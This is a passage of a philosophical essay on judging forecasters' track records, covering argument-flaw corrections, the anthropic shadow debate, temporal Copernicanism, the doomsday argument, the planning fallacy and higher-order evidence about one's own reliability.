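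Lipton argues that science is more like Kepler's case. Scientists propose theories, discard the ones that fail and use what they learned to make better ones, so we should expect a series of false theories even if they are getting closer to the truth. Roush agrees that past failures don't discredit present science and emphasises that its methods have changed. She illustrates a poor method with a man who falls past the 40th floor of a 60-storey building and says "So far, so good." He extrapolates from the last 20 floors and ignores what he knows about the ground. Checking for such conflicting evidence catches errors that simple extrapolation misses, and it doesn't seem to add new ones.

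Whether Petra resembles the unreliable informant or a developing science depends on what she did after her misses. The misses count almost fully against her next forecast if she kept the theory and changed only the dates, but less if she found out why the theory failed and now uses a method that would have caught the error. Roush puts the burden on the pessimist to show that the old failures still matter. That is reasonable for science, where anyone can look up how methods have improved, but too generous to an individual, since every forecaster with a bad record can say she has learned from it. Petra should have to show either that the new method would have given better answers on the old questions or that her recent forecasts have been more accurate.

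This favours narrow versions of the pessimistic argument. *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* argues that an induction over all of science undermines itself, but suggests that local ones are more promising, such as an inference from the poor reliability of medical research. A critic of Petra likewise has a better case if he limits it to her forecasts about robots.

### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

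A forecaster with no record at all can still allow for being wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe is really giving its probability on the assumption that the argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

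Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader puts the chance that it is flawed at one in a thousand, and the chance of the catastrophe if it is flawed at one in a thousand as well. The overall probability of the catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

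In the safety debate over the Large Hadron Collider, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the collider would cause a black-hole disaster, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). That figure assumes the physicists had everything right, but even a one in a trillion chance of an error in their reasoning is 10²⁸ times larger. This doesn't mean the danger was serious, since a flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion.

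The calculation for Petra has the same form, with "she is calibrated" in place of "the argument is sound". Her record is one way to estimate the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues had to use cruder guides, such as an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top journals.

"Probing the Improbable" says that correcting for a possible flaw in an argument matters little for middling probabilities, where it might change 10% to 10.001%. That is true when the chance of a flaw is about one in a thousand, but arguments about future technology are much less secure. A reader can estimate how much less by considering separately the three parts into which the paper divides an argument: its theory, its model and its calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate when he estimated the age of the Earth, because nobody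 knew about radioactive heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they predicted. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft to a calculation error, because two pieces of software used different units.

Suppose a reader thinks Petra's theory about robots has a 90% chance of being adequate, her model has an 80% chance of being adequate if the theory is, and her arithmetic has a 99% chance of being correct. Her argument then has a 71% chance of being sound. If her claim has a 90% chance of being true when the argument is sound, its overall probability must be between 64%, if the claim is certainly false when the argument is flawed, and 93%, if it is certainly true in that case. A reader who would give the claim a 50% chance without the argument arrives at 79%.

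This correction applies only to a number taken straight from an argument. If Petra's argument suggested 97% and she lowered it to 90% because she might be wrong, a reader who lowers it further for the same reason counts that doubt twice. Her record is more useful here because it shows how accurate her final forecasts were after any such adjustment.

Doubt about an argument pulls the forecast towards whatever one would believe without the argument, so it lowers very high estimates and raises very low ones. Superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%. If that figure rested on an argument with a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 0.1% in that case, the full probability would be about eleven times as high. Someone could object that this reasoning makes every remote danger look serious, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody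 knows of a way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster.

A second argument can reduce the chance of a hidden flaw if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 29% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is about 8%. But if Petra supports her claim with a cost curve and a survey of engineers who looked at the same curve, she has little more than one argument.

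Ord and colleagues also recommend testing an argument for a rare disaster on any smaller, more common disasters that it predicts. A forecaster can similarly test an argument for a distant date on the earlier developments it predicts. If Petra's theory implies that warehouse robots will cost half as much by 2030, she can record that prediction now and check it ten years before her main forecast comes due.

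## Failed predictions of extinction and what survivors can infer

Nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of human extinction, so every such forecast that has been scored was a miss. This would be true even if the forecasters were excellent judges of the danger.

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a blog post by Cold Button Issues, argues that failed predictions of apocalypse prove very little. It responds to Ryan Briggs's point that people have often predicted that the world would end or be upended by gods, and that as far as we know they have always been wrong. The blogger replies that we could only find ourselves in a world that hadn't ended, because otherwise we wouldn't be here. For all we know, doomsday preachers may be very good at predicting the end of the world, since we can only check their predictions when they fail.

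### The anthropic shadow

The post takes this idea from *Anthropic Shadow* by Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), a paper about estimating the risk of natural disasters such as asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that nobody could observe, because they would have left no observers.

In the paper's simplest model, a catastrophe has probability *P* of happening in some past period, and humanity has probability *Q* of surviving it. Among worlds that still have people in them, the share with such a catastrophe in their past is:

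PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and his co-authors suppose a 50% chance of a catastrophe and a 10% chance of surviving it. Of 1,000 such worlds, 500 have no catastrophe, and 50 of the other 500 survive theirs. About 9% of the inhabited worlds (50 of 550) therefore have a catastrophe in their past, while the true probability of one is 50%, or 5.5 times as high.

If nobody can survive a type of catastrophe, no inhabited world will have one in its past, however common such catastrophes are. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly wipe us out. They apply this to the safety of particle colliders. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon with more energy than colliders produce for about 4.5 billion years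 without destroying them. By Ćirković and colleagues' reasoning, this record gives no reassurance, because we could not have observed a different one.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) presents an earlier version of the model and considers the impact that contributed to a mass extinction about 65 million years ago. Only an impact within a narrow range of sizes would have led to human beings, so that impact's size may be a poor guide to the size of typical impacts on Earth.

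Both papers are about geological records, and Ćirković and colleagues say that deep history generally can't tell us much about dangers that people create. Cold Button Issues therefore goes well beyond the papers in using the anthropic shadow to defend people who wrongly predicted extinction.

### Three doomsdays that passed

Suppose a forecaster called Vera said in 1990, 2000 and 2010 that an experiment due that year had a 50% chance of killing everyone. All three experiments went ahead, and everyone lived. If her figures were right, the chance of surviving all three was 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1 in 8. If the experiments were harmless, survival was certain, which makes it eight times as likely as under her figures. A reader who started with even odds between these two possibilities should now give Vera's figures a 1 in 9 chance of being right, or about 11%.

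We can multiply Vera's figures even if she relied on the same theory each time, because she gave the second experiment 50% after seeing everyone survive the first, and the third 50% after seeing everyone survive both.

Someone who defends Vera with the anthropic shadow would argue that anyone who examines her record will always find that humanity survived. On this argument, the probability of observing survival is 1 whether she was right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 to 1 and her three misses are not evidence against her.

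How much depends on this dispute varies with how bold the forecasts were.

| Risk she gave each experiment | Chance of surviving all three | Evidence for "harmless" over her figure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 1,000 to 1 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 8 to 1 |
| 10% | 73% | 1.4 to 1 |
| 1% | 97% | 1.03 to 1 |

On the shadow view, every entry in the last column should be 1 to 1. The entry for the forecaster who said 1% is already close to that, so the shadow argument makes a real difference only for people who predicted extinction confidently.

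### Tiles, skies and volcanoes

The EA Forum wiki entry *Anthropic shadow* treats the effect as real. It also lists a 2019 question from Toby Crisford, who asked for the reasoning behind the effect. He got no good answer, and he explained his difficulty using an example about a coin in the comments on Cold Button Issues' post.

Suppose people each flip a biased coin hundreds of times, and each time it lands heads, someone may paint the flipper's blue tile red. Those who still have a blue tile at the end will, on average, have seen fewer heads than the coin's bias would suggest, just as survivors will have seen fewer catastrophes. But a person with a blue tile should still estimate the bias by simply counting the heads. The bias affects the tile only through the heads, so the tile's color adds no information once she has counted them.

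Cold Button Issues replied that people in the coin example can see either colour, whereas dead people see nothing. Crisford agreed that this is a difference but couldn't see why it should change the answer.

He developed the argument in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford, 2022). On an imaginary planet, catastrophes never kill anyone, but each may permanently turn the sky from blue to green. Let λ be the rate of catastrophes and *n* the number in the planet's records. The probability of finding *n* catastrophes and a blue sky is:

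Pr(n and blue | λ) = Pr(n | λ) × Pr(blue | n)

The last term doesn't contain λ, so the colour of the sky can't favour one rate over another once the inhabitants know *n*. The same probability can also be written as:

Pr(n and blue | λ) = Pr(blue | λ) × Pr(n | blue, λ)

The last term contains the bias that worries believers in the shadow, because when the sky is blue, the records will show too few catastrophes for any given rate. But the term before it is larger for low rates, since the sky is more likely to stay blue when catastrophes are rare. The two effects cancel exactly, so the shadow argument is wrong to count only the first.

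The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, reached the same conclusion in more detail. His central character, Jack, lives on a planet where a supervolcano may erupt before each generation, and where each eruption may end all life. Jack knows how deadly eruptions are and can count the past ones, and he wants to know how likely they are. Thomas describes two effects that cancel:

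- Life has survived for a long time, which is evidence that eruptions are rare.
- Given that life has survived, eruptions have probably been more frequent than the record suggests.

To illustrate with Thomas's numbers, suppose each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone, and Jack finds one eruption in eleven generations. Jack compares the hypothesis that the chance of an eruption is 1 in 11 per generation with the hypothesis that it is 1 in 2.

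| Jack's evidence | Odds in favour of 1 in 11 over 1 in 2 |
|---|---|
| Life survived all eleven generations | 281 to 1 |
| One eruption, given that life survived | 1 to 3.9 |
| Both together | 72 to 1 |
| One eruption in eleven, ignoring survival | 72 to 1 |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow. Most survivors on a planet with the lower risk would have seen no eruptions, so even one is evidence of the higher risk. Someone who looked only at this row would conclude that eruptions are probably 5.5 times as common as they appear. But Jack already had much stronger evidence for the lower risk, because anyone was alive at all. Thomas calls ignoring that evidence a form of base-rate neglect.

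### The net, the dog and the Martian

Thomas thinks the shadow argument persuades people because it resembles a sound argument about fishing. Sarah fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes, and catches only fish longer than six inches. She can't infer from her catch whether the pond contains small fish. Similarly, it seems, Jack could never have found a fatal eruption, so he can infer nothing from not finding one.

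But suppose Sarah knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in that pond. The large holes are then good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she couldn't have caught any if it did. Her inference depends on why the net has large holes. Jack's similarly depends on why there are people to examine the rocks at all, and their existence is more likely if the risk of fatal eruptions is low.

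Studies of survivors have the same ambiguity. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none of them has died of a heart attack is no evidence about the diet. If he had instead picked ten young people on the diet and all of them had reached a hundred, that would be strong evidence for it. Humanity's survival isn't exactly like either case, so Thomas builds a chain of examples from an ordinary coin to Jack's planet and checks whether any step changes the answer.

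Jacob flips a coin many times to measure its bias. He then repeats the experiment beside his dog, which has a known chance of barking each time it sees heads. The dog never barks. Silence is more likely if there were few heads, but Jacob has already counted the heads, so he learns nothing new about the coin from the silence. The dog has the same role as Crisford's tile.

The next step replaces the coin with eruptions on Earth and Jacob with Jill, who lives safely on Mars. Jill would exist even if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so none of Earth's history is in her anthropic shadow. She can count the eruptions and estimate the risk from them in the usual way.

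The last step of the argument goes from Jill to Jack. They know the same things about the Earth and about each other, except that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Thomas can't see how that difference could be evidence about volcanoes. What people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and Jack and Jill have the same evidence, even though only Jill could have discovered a fatal eruption.

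By this reasoning, the 8 to 1 against Vera still holds. A Martian who heard her three forecasts and then watched everyone on Earth survive would think less of her as a forecaster, and we have no reason to disagree.

### Should anyone be surprised to be alive?

One could save the shadow argument by claiming that people should never treat their own existence as evidence, because they could not have observed the alternative. Crisford tests this claim with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and another fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. If survival is no evidence, you should still think you were equally likely to have picked either gun.

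Jonas Moss, commenting on Crisford's post, at first accepted this result and said that intuition is a bad guide to such puzzles. Crisford then asked about a second round. A player who learned nothing from surviving the first round should be willing to swap guns for a trivial reward, while one who treats survival as evidence will keep the same gun. Before the game starts, a player who plans to keep the gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to swap has about 1 chance in 1,000, because swapping guarantees one shot with the dangerous gun. Moss then agreed that it looked incoherent to ignore the risk of death when learning about the gun but not when deciding what to do with it. He withdrew his original argument but remained uncomfortable with pretending that anyone could have observed not existing.

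This reply is strong because it doesn't rely on intuitions about evidence. If two kinds of experiment had looked equally dangerous beforehand, a government that accepted the shadow argument would be as willing to try one that had never been run as to repeat one that had always ended safely.

### What the reply assumes about observers

The reply depends on Thomas's assumption that if Jacob knows a coin's bias, he should give heads exactly that probability, even when the result will affect how many people ever live. Some philosophers apply this seemingly obvious rule to an imaginary person who doesn't yet know who he is, which can give a different answer once he finds out. Thomas prefers to trust ordinary reasoning about chances and ignore the imaginary person.

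Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, shows in his comments on Thomas's paper that the main rival theories, the self-sampling assumption and the self-indication assumption, also reject the anthropic shadow. Under the first, you reason as if you had been picked at random from all the observers in the actual world. Under the second, you also treat worlds with more observers as more likely to be yours.

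In one of his examples, the yearly risk from a supervolcano is equally likely to be 50% or 10%, and the world can last at most two years. Under both assumptions, someone alive in the second year should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 36%. Treating survival as ordinary evidence gives the same result (0.5 divided by the sum of 0.5 and 0.9).

If the world might last for a third year, self-sampling gives 40%, while self-indication still gives 36%. Trammell attributes the gap to the doomsday argument, which concerns how many people are still to come. Under both theories, survival is still evidence of safety.

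The shadow argument in its purest form requires the probability to stay at 50%. That would take a different rule, under which one first picks a moment in history and then picks a world from those where somebody is still alive at that moment. Trammell doesn't think anyone has defended such a rule, and he expects its consequences to be stranger than those of the usual theories.

Crisford had found much the same loophole. The shadow argument can work if there are very many inhabited planets and you count yourself only among observers at the same point in their planet's history as you. But it's hard to say what "the same point" means for aliens. It could mean 4.5 billion years after the planet formed, or 100,000 years after its inhabitants began to speak.

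In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the EA Forum's discussion of Thomas's paper, a commenter was willing to accept this. The commenter thought that there probably are many inhabited planets, and that any reasoning about such questions requires odd choices about which observers to count. That is a fair defence of the shadow as a philosophical possibility, but it is much less useful to Vera. She would first have to persuade her critics to adopt a rule that almost nobody holds, and then explain why they should use it for her forecasts and not for roulette.

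Part of the original worry is still correct. If a town has had no rain for a month, someone who takes the past frequency as the chance of rain will say zero, which is certainly too low. Trammell points out that the shadow papers are right that past frequency underestimates extinction risk in the same way, and that this has nothing to do with observers. In both cases, the remedy is to start with a reasonable estimate and lower it as time passes without the event.

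How much survival should lower an estimate of extinction risk depends on how long the survival has lasted. Thomas discusses a 2019 estimate of natural extinction risk, based on the roughly 200,000 years that our species has existed. Surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the yearly risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 7 in 100,000. No technology has a record like this. If nuclear weapons had carried a 1% chance of extinction every year since 1945, humanity would have had about a 45% chance of surviving the first 80 years, so our survival favours "no risk" over 1% a year by only a little more than two to one.

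### Failures that the shadow cannot excuse

The shadow argument, even if accepted, applies only to disasters that would have left nobody to record them. In the formula above, setting *Q* to 1 leaves the observed share equal to *P*, so there is no bias for a disaster that everybody survives. The argument doesn't help defend Stanley Baldwin's warning that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, because people on other continents would have noticed if he had been right. The same is true of predictions of famine, economic collapse or mass unemployment.

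The fact that only survivors can look back on a prediction of extinction does not excuse a failed prediction that a technology will arrive. If engineers had built the machines Herbert Simon expected by 1980, people would have been there to see them, so his miss counts fully against his judgement of dates.

A forecast can predict both that a technology will arrive and that it will cause extinction, such as "superhuman AI will exist by 2010 and will kill everyone within a week". Survivors can still test the claim about the technology, even if nobody would have survived the AI's arrival. Such a machine would have needed years of development, with weaker versions along the way, and people living in 2009 could check for them. If there were none, the forecaster was wrong about the technology, however deadly the finished machine would have been.

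Near misses are useful in the same way. One commenter on Cold Button Issues' post observed that scientists know of few or no past disasters that came close to killing everyone. If disasters on that scale were frequent and usually killed everyone, survivors should still find traces of several near misses. This check works for volcanoes and asteroids, which vary in size, but it wouldn't work for a danger that either does nothing or kills everyone.

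Failed religious prophecies are still poor evidence against modern warnings. They fail Lipton's test, because a preacher who expected the Last Judgement in 1844 would have been wrong whether or not AI is dangerous. Cold Button Issues is right that people shouldn't take much comfort from his failure, but the reason is that it has barely any bearing on AI, not the anthropic shadow.

### Is it arrogant to think one's own time is special?

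Another argument is based only on when the forecaster lives, not on what past prophets said. Anyone who expects a transformative technology soon is claiming to live at an extraordinary time, and people in most periods have been tempted to think that about their own.

The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, argues that we should generally assume we don't live in an especially important period of human history. The name comes from the principle in cosmology that the Earth has no privileged place in the universe. He supposes that humanity will last about 300,000 years and that the writer Yuval Noah Harari, who expects AI to transform the world, will live for 100. He asks how likely it is that those 100 years include the most important period in human history. One lifetime is 0.033% of the total (deBoer printed .33% by mistake). He adds that human psychology gives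 us every reason to overrate our own time.

Scott Alexander, whom deBoer had criticized, objects in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (Astral Codex Ten) that the probability depends on the kind of event. The timing of large asteroid strikes doesn't depend on human activity, so 0.033% is the right chance that the largest one in human history falls within a given lifetime. But the number of great playwrights depends on how many people there are, so the chance that the greatest one is alive now is about 7%, the share of all humans ever born who are alive today.

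Inventions depend on economic and technical progress, which has been very uneven. Alexander estimates that 15% to 20% of all such progress, measured proportionally, has happened during deBoer's life. He therefore gives a 15% chance that a lifetime like deBoer's contains the most exciting technological advance so far. He doubles this to about 30% for another change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution in our lifetime, because there have been two so far.

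The physicist J. Richard Gott had already drawn a similar conclusion from the Copernican principle. Farnam Street's *copernican principle* quotes his answer to people who say that we live in a special age of space travel and genetic engineering. He says that most people live in centuries with large populations, and since people make discoveries, most people should expect to live when many discoveries are being made.

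Alexander's 30% is about 900 times deBoer's 0.033%, so this is the reference class problem again, in an extreme form. Alexander's reference class is much better for technology, because new machines depend on research and investment, and the modern world has far more of both than the Stone Age did. His figure is still rough, since it relies on only two past revolutions, his reading of a productivity chart by eye, and the assumption that the coming decades will contain about as much progress as the last few.

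DeBoer's figure is also too narrow for his argument, because it concerns the most important period in history, which only one lifetime can contain. A forecaster of transformative technology needs to claim only that a period is very important, and many lifetimes can contain such a period.

deBoer replies in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe* that, by Alexander's reasoning, someone in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had just as much cause to feel special. This is true but a weak objection, because those people were living through the industrial revolution and its consequences, and many of them would have been right to feel special.

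DeBoer's more serious point is that progress has slowed sharply since about 1970. He compares two 50-year periods. Between 1910 and 1960, running water and electricity reached nearly every American home, and deaths in the first year of life fell from about 15% to 2.6%. Between 1960 and 2010, Americans got better versions of the same things, and infant deaths fell to 0.6%. If progress has slowed, a forecaster shouldn't assume that growth will keep accelerating until it produces a revolution. But Alexander's 15% estimate comes from productivity figures that already include the slowdown, so deBoer's evidence doesn't bring it anywhere near 0.033%.

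If people feel that their time is special just as often in ordinary periods as in extraordinary ones, the feeling has a likelihood ratio of 1, and forecasters should give it no weight. They can still use evidence that doesn't depend on the feeling, such as a measured rise in what machines can do.

### The most influential time

In *Are we living at hinge of history* (2020), the philosopher William MacAskill considers the related question of whether people today are better placed than anyone before or after them to affect the long-run future. He thinks they probably aren't, because civilisation may last a very long time and a more influential period could still come. When an argument leads to such an unlikely conclusion, he says, the argument is more likely to contain a mistake than the conclusion is to be true.

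MacAskill also makes an inductive argument that is more like a track record. People in 1600 who wanted to help the distant future knew very little about how to do so, and might have done best by leaving money and knowledge to their successors. The same was true of later generations, though less so each time. If knowledge and opportunities keep growing, our successors will probably be better placed than we are, just as we are better placed than our predecessors.

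This is a reasonable extrapolation, but it assumes that we will have successors, which forecasters of extinction dispute. It also has little bearing on whether a technology will arrive. AI could transform the economy in the 2030s even if people in the year 3000 have far more influence over the long run.

### The doomsday argument

The idea that you are unlikely to be special can also support people who expect disaster. The doomsday argument starts from the roughly 115 billion people born so far. Suppose humanity will total either 200 billion people or 200 trillion. If you reason as though you had been picked at random from everyone who will ever live, your birth rank is 1,000 times more probable if the total is 200 billion. Someone who gave the smaller total a 1% chance should then raise that to about 91%.

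*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends a version of the doomsday argument and concludes that the yearly risk of a global catastrophe is now above 0.2%, which would compound to about 18% over a century. The self-indication assumption blocks the argument, because it makes a world with 1,000 times as many people 1,000 times more likely to be yours, which cancels the factor of 1,000 by which the doomsday argument counts against that world. Bostrom, who also co-wrote the anthropic shadow paper, rejects the doomsday argument because it works only for people who count themselves in a very broad class of observers. Crisford thinks the anthropic shadow argument should be rejected for a similar reason, since it requires a very narrow class.

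The doomsday argument doesn't remove the evidence from survival either. In another of Trammell's examples, a world lasts at most two periods, and the risk that it ends after the first is either 50% or zero. Someone who starts with even odds and uses self-sampling raises the probability of the higher risk to 60% in the first period because of the doomsday argument. If the world reaches the second period, that probability falls to one in three, the same answer that self-indication gives.

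The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has proposed a variant of the doomsday argument based on how important we are. If humanity has an enormous future and people alive now can decide whether it happens, then we are among the most important people who will ever live, which seems very unlikely beforehand. We could avoid this conclusion by becoming more confident that humanity won't last, or much less confident that we can affect the long run. Someone who shares deBoer's suspicion of special times therefore can't treat it simply as a reason for calm, because our time would also be less special if very little history followed it.

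Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver objected in 1998 that the doomsday argument would have had a poor track record. They imagined a population that dies out after 1,000 people have been born. Each person, in order of birth, uses the argument to predict that the final total will be at most twice the number born so far. The first 499 people are wrong and the other 501 are right, which is hardly better than a coin toss.

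Bostrom answered that the argument supports this prediction only at about even odds, so about half of the predictions should be right. If each person instead predicts that the total will be at most three times the number so far, 667 of the 1,000 are right, and with thirty times, 967 are. The argument is therefore well calibrated in this example, and the 499 failures are no evidence against it. Bostrom's reply is correct, but it shows only that the method works for the population as a whole. Someone with other information about her own position, such as evidence about the dangers of a technology, may have good reason to expect a different result.

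The same record can also look much worse if one counts periods instead of people. Suppose each generation is twice as large as the one before, starting with 1 person and ending with 512 in the tenth, for a total of 1,023. If everyone predicts that the total will be at most twice the number born so far, the 512 people in the last generation are right and the 511 before them are wrong. About half of the people are right, but a historian who lists the predictions by generation will find nine failures and one success.

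## Judging one's own judgement

The calculations about Petra assumed that someone else was reading her record. She could do the same calculations herself, but she has an explanation for each miss and would like those explanations to be true. Psychologists have studied how people in her position treat everyday forecasts whose outcomes are known within days or weeks.

### Students who knew they were usually late

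The planning fallacy is the habit of confidently expecting one's own project to go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in 1979. Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested it on students in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994).

In the first study, 37 psychology students predicted when they would hand in their final-year theses. The 33 who finished during the study had predicted an average of 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only 30% of the 37 met their best estimate, and fewer than half met even the date they had given for the case in which everything went as poorly as it possibly could. Their forecasts were still quite informative, because students who expected to take longer tended to do so (the correlation was 0.77).

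In a second study, students were on average 74% certain of finishing a piece of schoolwork by the time they predicted, but 37% did. For jobs such as fixing a bicycle, they were 70% certain and 43% finished on time. Telling some of them that researchers would check their accuracy made no difference, so a wish to impress the researchers doesn't explain the optimism.

A third group thought aloud while predicting. About 71% of their thoughts were about how the work would go and 3% about what might go wrong. Only 7% were about past projects, and nearly all of those were about projects that had gone well. The students then explained why one of their own projects and one of a friend's had been late. Independent raters judged the causes students gave for their own delays to be more temporary and more specific than those they gave for their friends'. Buehler and colleagues give the example of an academic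 who blames last weekend's unfinished work on a visit from his in-laws and expects to finish everything this weekend because they are away.

His explanation may well be true, but he could still be wrong to expect a clear weekend, even if the in-laws don't come. If ten unrelated setbacks each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 65%.

The fourth study tested ways to correct the bias. The 123 students in it had one or two weeks to finish a computer assignment that took about an hour. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work, typically about a day before. A third group also worked out when they would finish this assignment if they kept to their usual margin, and wrote a plausible story in which they finished at that time.

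| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |
| Recalled past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% |
| Recalled it and linked it to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% |

Recalling the past did almost nothing by itself to reduce students' optimism. They wrote down that they usually finished a day before the deadline, then predicted they would finish much earlier than that. Linking the past to the present task removed the bias, but it didn't make individual predictions more accurate. The predictions missed by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 in the group with no prompt, because they were now as likely to be too late as too early.

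In the last study, observers predicted when other people would finish. They made more use of the past and erred in the opposite direction, expecting the work to take longer than it did. Outside judges are therefore a useful but biased check on a forecaster.

*Backward planning*, a later paper on the same problem, lists studies in which people underestimated how long many personal, academic and work tasks would take. It is less clear how far this finding applies to technology forecasts. The students were predicting their own work, which they controlled and wanted to finish. An engineer predicting when her own laboratory will have a working reactor is in a similar position, but someone forecasting a whole industry from outside has no plan of their own to be optimistic about.

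### Almost right

In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock also looked at how specialists defended forecasts that had failed. Some said they had been almost right, because the predicted event had nearly happened. Others said only the timing was off. Still others blamed a shock from outside their subject, or said theirs had been the right mistake to make because the opposite one would have been worse.

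Tetlock gives an example in *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*. In the early 1980s, American liberals worried that President Reagan was driving the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism, while conservatives thought the Soviet system could not change. Neither side expected Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. Afterwards, almost everyone felt they had been right in some way. Conservatives, for instance, said that American pressure had forced the Soviets to change.

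These defences are sometimes legitimate. "Almost right" is fair when the evidence for the near miss doesn't depend on the forecaster's own theory, as when her candidate loses by 500 votes. She must also apply the same standard to her successes. Suppose she got 12 of 20 forecasts right and wants to count three near misses as well, for a total of 15. If three of her successes were just as narrow, she was almost wrong about those, so the total should stay at 12.

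A forecaster can legitimately say "only the timing was off" once the event has happened, if the delay was short compared with how far ahead the forecast looked. Kurzweil's defence of his Turing test date would be legitimate if a computer passed the test a few years late. Before the event happens, the phrase is a new forecast that the event is still coming, not an explanation of the miss. The forecaster should give this new forecast a date and a probability so that others can score it too.

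Blaming an outside shock is a good defence of a forecast that was conditional from the start, such as "by 2030, unless there is a war", but a poor defence of an unconditional one. Buehler and colleagues mention that British Columbia joined Canada in 1871 on condition that a railway reach the west coast by 1881. A depression and political changes delayed it until 1885. Nobody in 1871 could have predicted that particular depression, but a ten-year promise ought to leave room for some setback of that size.

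A forecaster can defend a missed forecast more credibly if she listed in advance the events that would excuse it. If she thinks of an excuse only after the miss, she should assume she could have found one for almost any outcome.

### Reading oneself like a thermometer

How people should use such a record is a philosophical question. A record of past errors is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives the standard example of a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach an airport fifty miles beyond the planned one. She then sees that she is at 10,500 feet, where a shortage of oxygen can impair people's judgement without their noticing. Her altitude is a reason to doubt her calculation, even though it is not evidence about the fuel.

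One view is that she should treat her beliefs like the readings of an instrument. We rely on a thermometer only as far as we think it is reliable, and if we know that it reads two degrees high, we subtract two degrees. The equivalent for a forecaster is her calibration curve:

PR(q | P(q) = x) = y

If a forecaster gives a claim *q* probability *x*, and the objective probability that *q* is true when she does so is *y*, she should replace *x* with *y*. This is Roush's rule of matching one's confidence to one's hit rate. She needs a separate correction for each level of confidence, because people are often most overconfident when they feel most certain.

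In *On overrating oneself... and knowing it*, Elga (2003) considers how people should respond to evidence that most people overrate themselves. In one survey he cites, 94% of college professors said their work was above average. He examines three excuses for not lowering one's opinion of oneself, and a forecaster with a bad record could use a version of each.

The first excuse is that the evidence is merely statistical and doesn't apply to this particular case. Elga answers that a pilot who learns in mid-air that altimeters tend to read too high should lower his estimate of his altitude, even though he has learned nothing about his own altimeter in particular. The second is that people use different criteria, so cautious drivers and fast drivers can each be excellent by their own standards. This explains some of the results, but people also overestimate how quickly they will recover from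 an illness, where there is little room to choose one's criteria. Kurzweil's broad readings of his own predictions are an example of this excuse in forecasting. The third is that the studies were about other kinds of people, usually students. Researchers have found the same bias in managers and professors, and Elga sees every reason to expect it in philosophers.

Elga accepted all this, but he says he thought less of his own abilities only while he sat in his office thinking about the research, and returned to his usual opinion in everyday life. If he had learned that people overestimate how long they spend in lifts, he would have revised his estimate of his own time in lifts at once. People in experiments he cites resisted even more. After being told about the bias, they agreed that others overrate themselves but insisted that their own ratings were accurate or too modest.

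Elga thinks this wavering is tolerable because he would make the correction whenever someone drew his attention to it. That may be enough for a person deciding whether to shoot or pass in a basketball game, but it isn't enough for a forecaster, who may write a confident essay in the everyday state with nobody to remind her. She would do better to work out her correction from her record once, write it down, and apply it to every probability she publishes.

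*On treating oneself and others as thermometers* (White, 2009) is about an uncomfortable consequence of the instrument view. If I treat myself and you as two thermometers, it seems that I can't trust my own convictions over yours unless I already had reason to think I was more likely to be right. Suppose Petra says 90%, an equally well-informed colleague says 30%, and their past accuracy is the same. An onlooker would have no reason to prefer Petra's number, so on this view Petra has none either. White offers some probabilistic considerations suggesting that the problem may not be as bad as it seems. It is less serious for forecasters than for philosophers, because philosophers can seldom check which of them has been right more often.

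### Whether a sound argument escapes the record

The opposite view is that good reasoning justifies its conclusion whatever the reasoner's track record. If the pilot's calculation was correct, her instruments did support her conclusion, and a rule of reasoning still applies to someone who has evidence that she may have broken it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Weatherson and Coates defend a position of this kind.

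Their view can lead to an odd result, where the pilot believes she has enough fuel but also believes that her evidence may not support this. Sophie Horowitz objects that such a pilot would have to conclude that she had reached a true belief by luck. She would even have to be grateful for the shortage of oxygen if it had caused her to ignore the altimeter.

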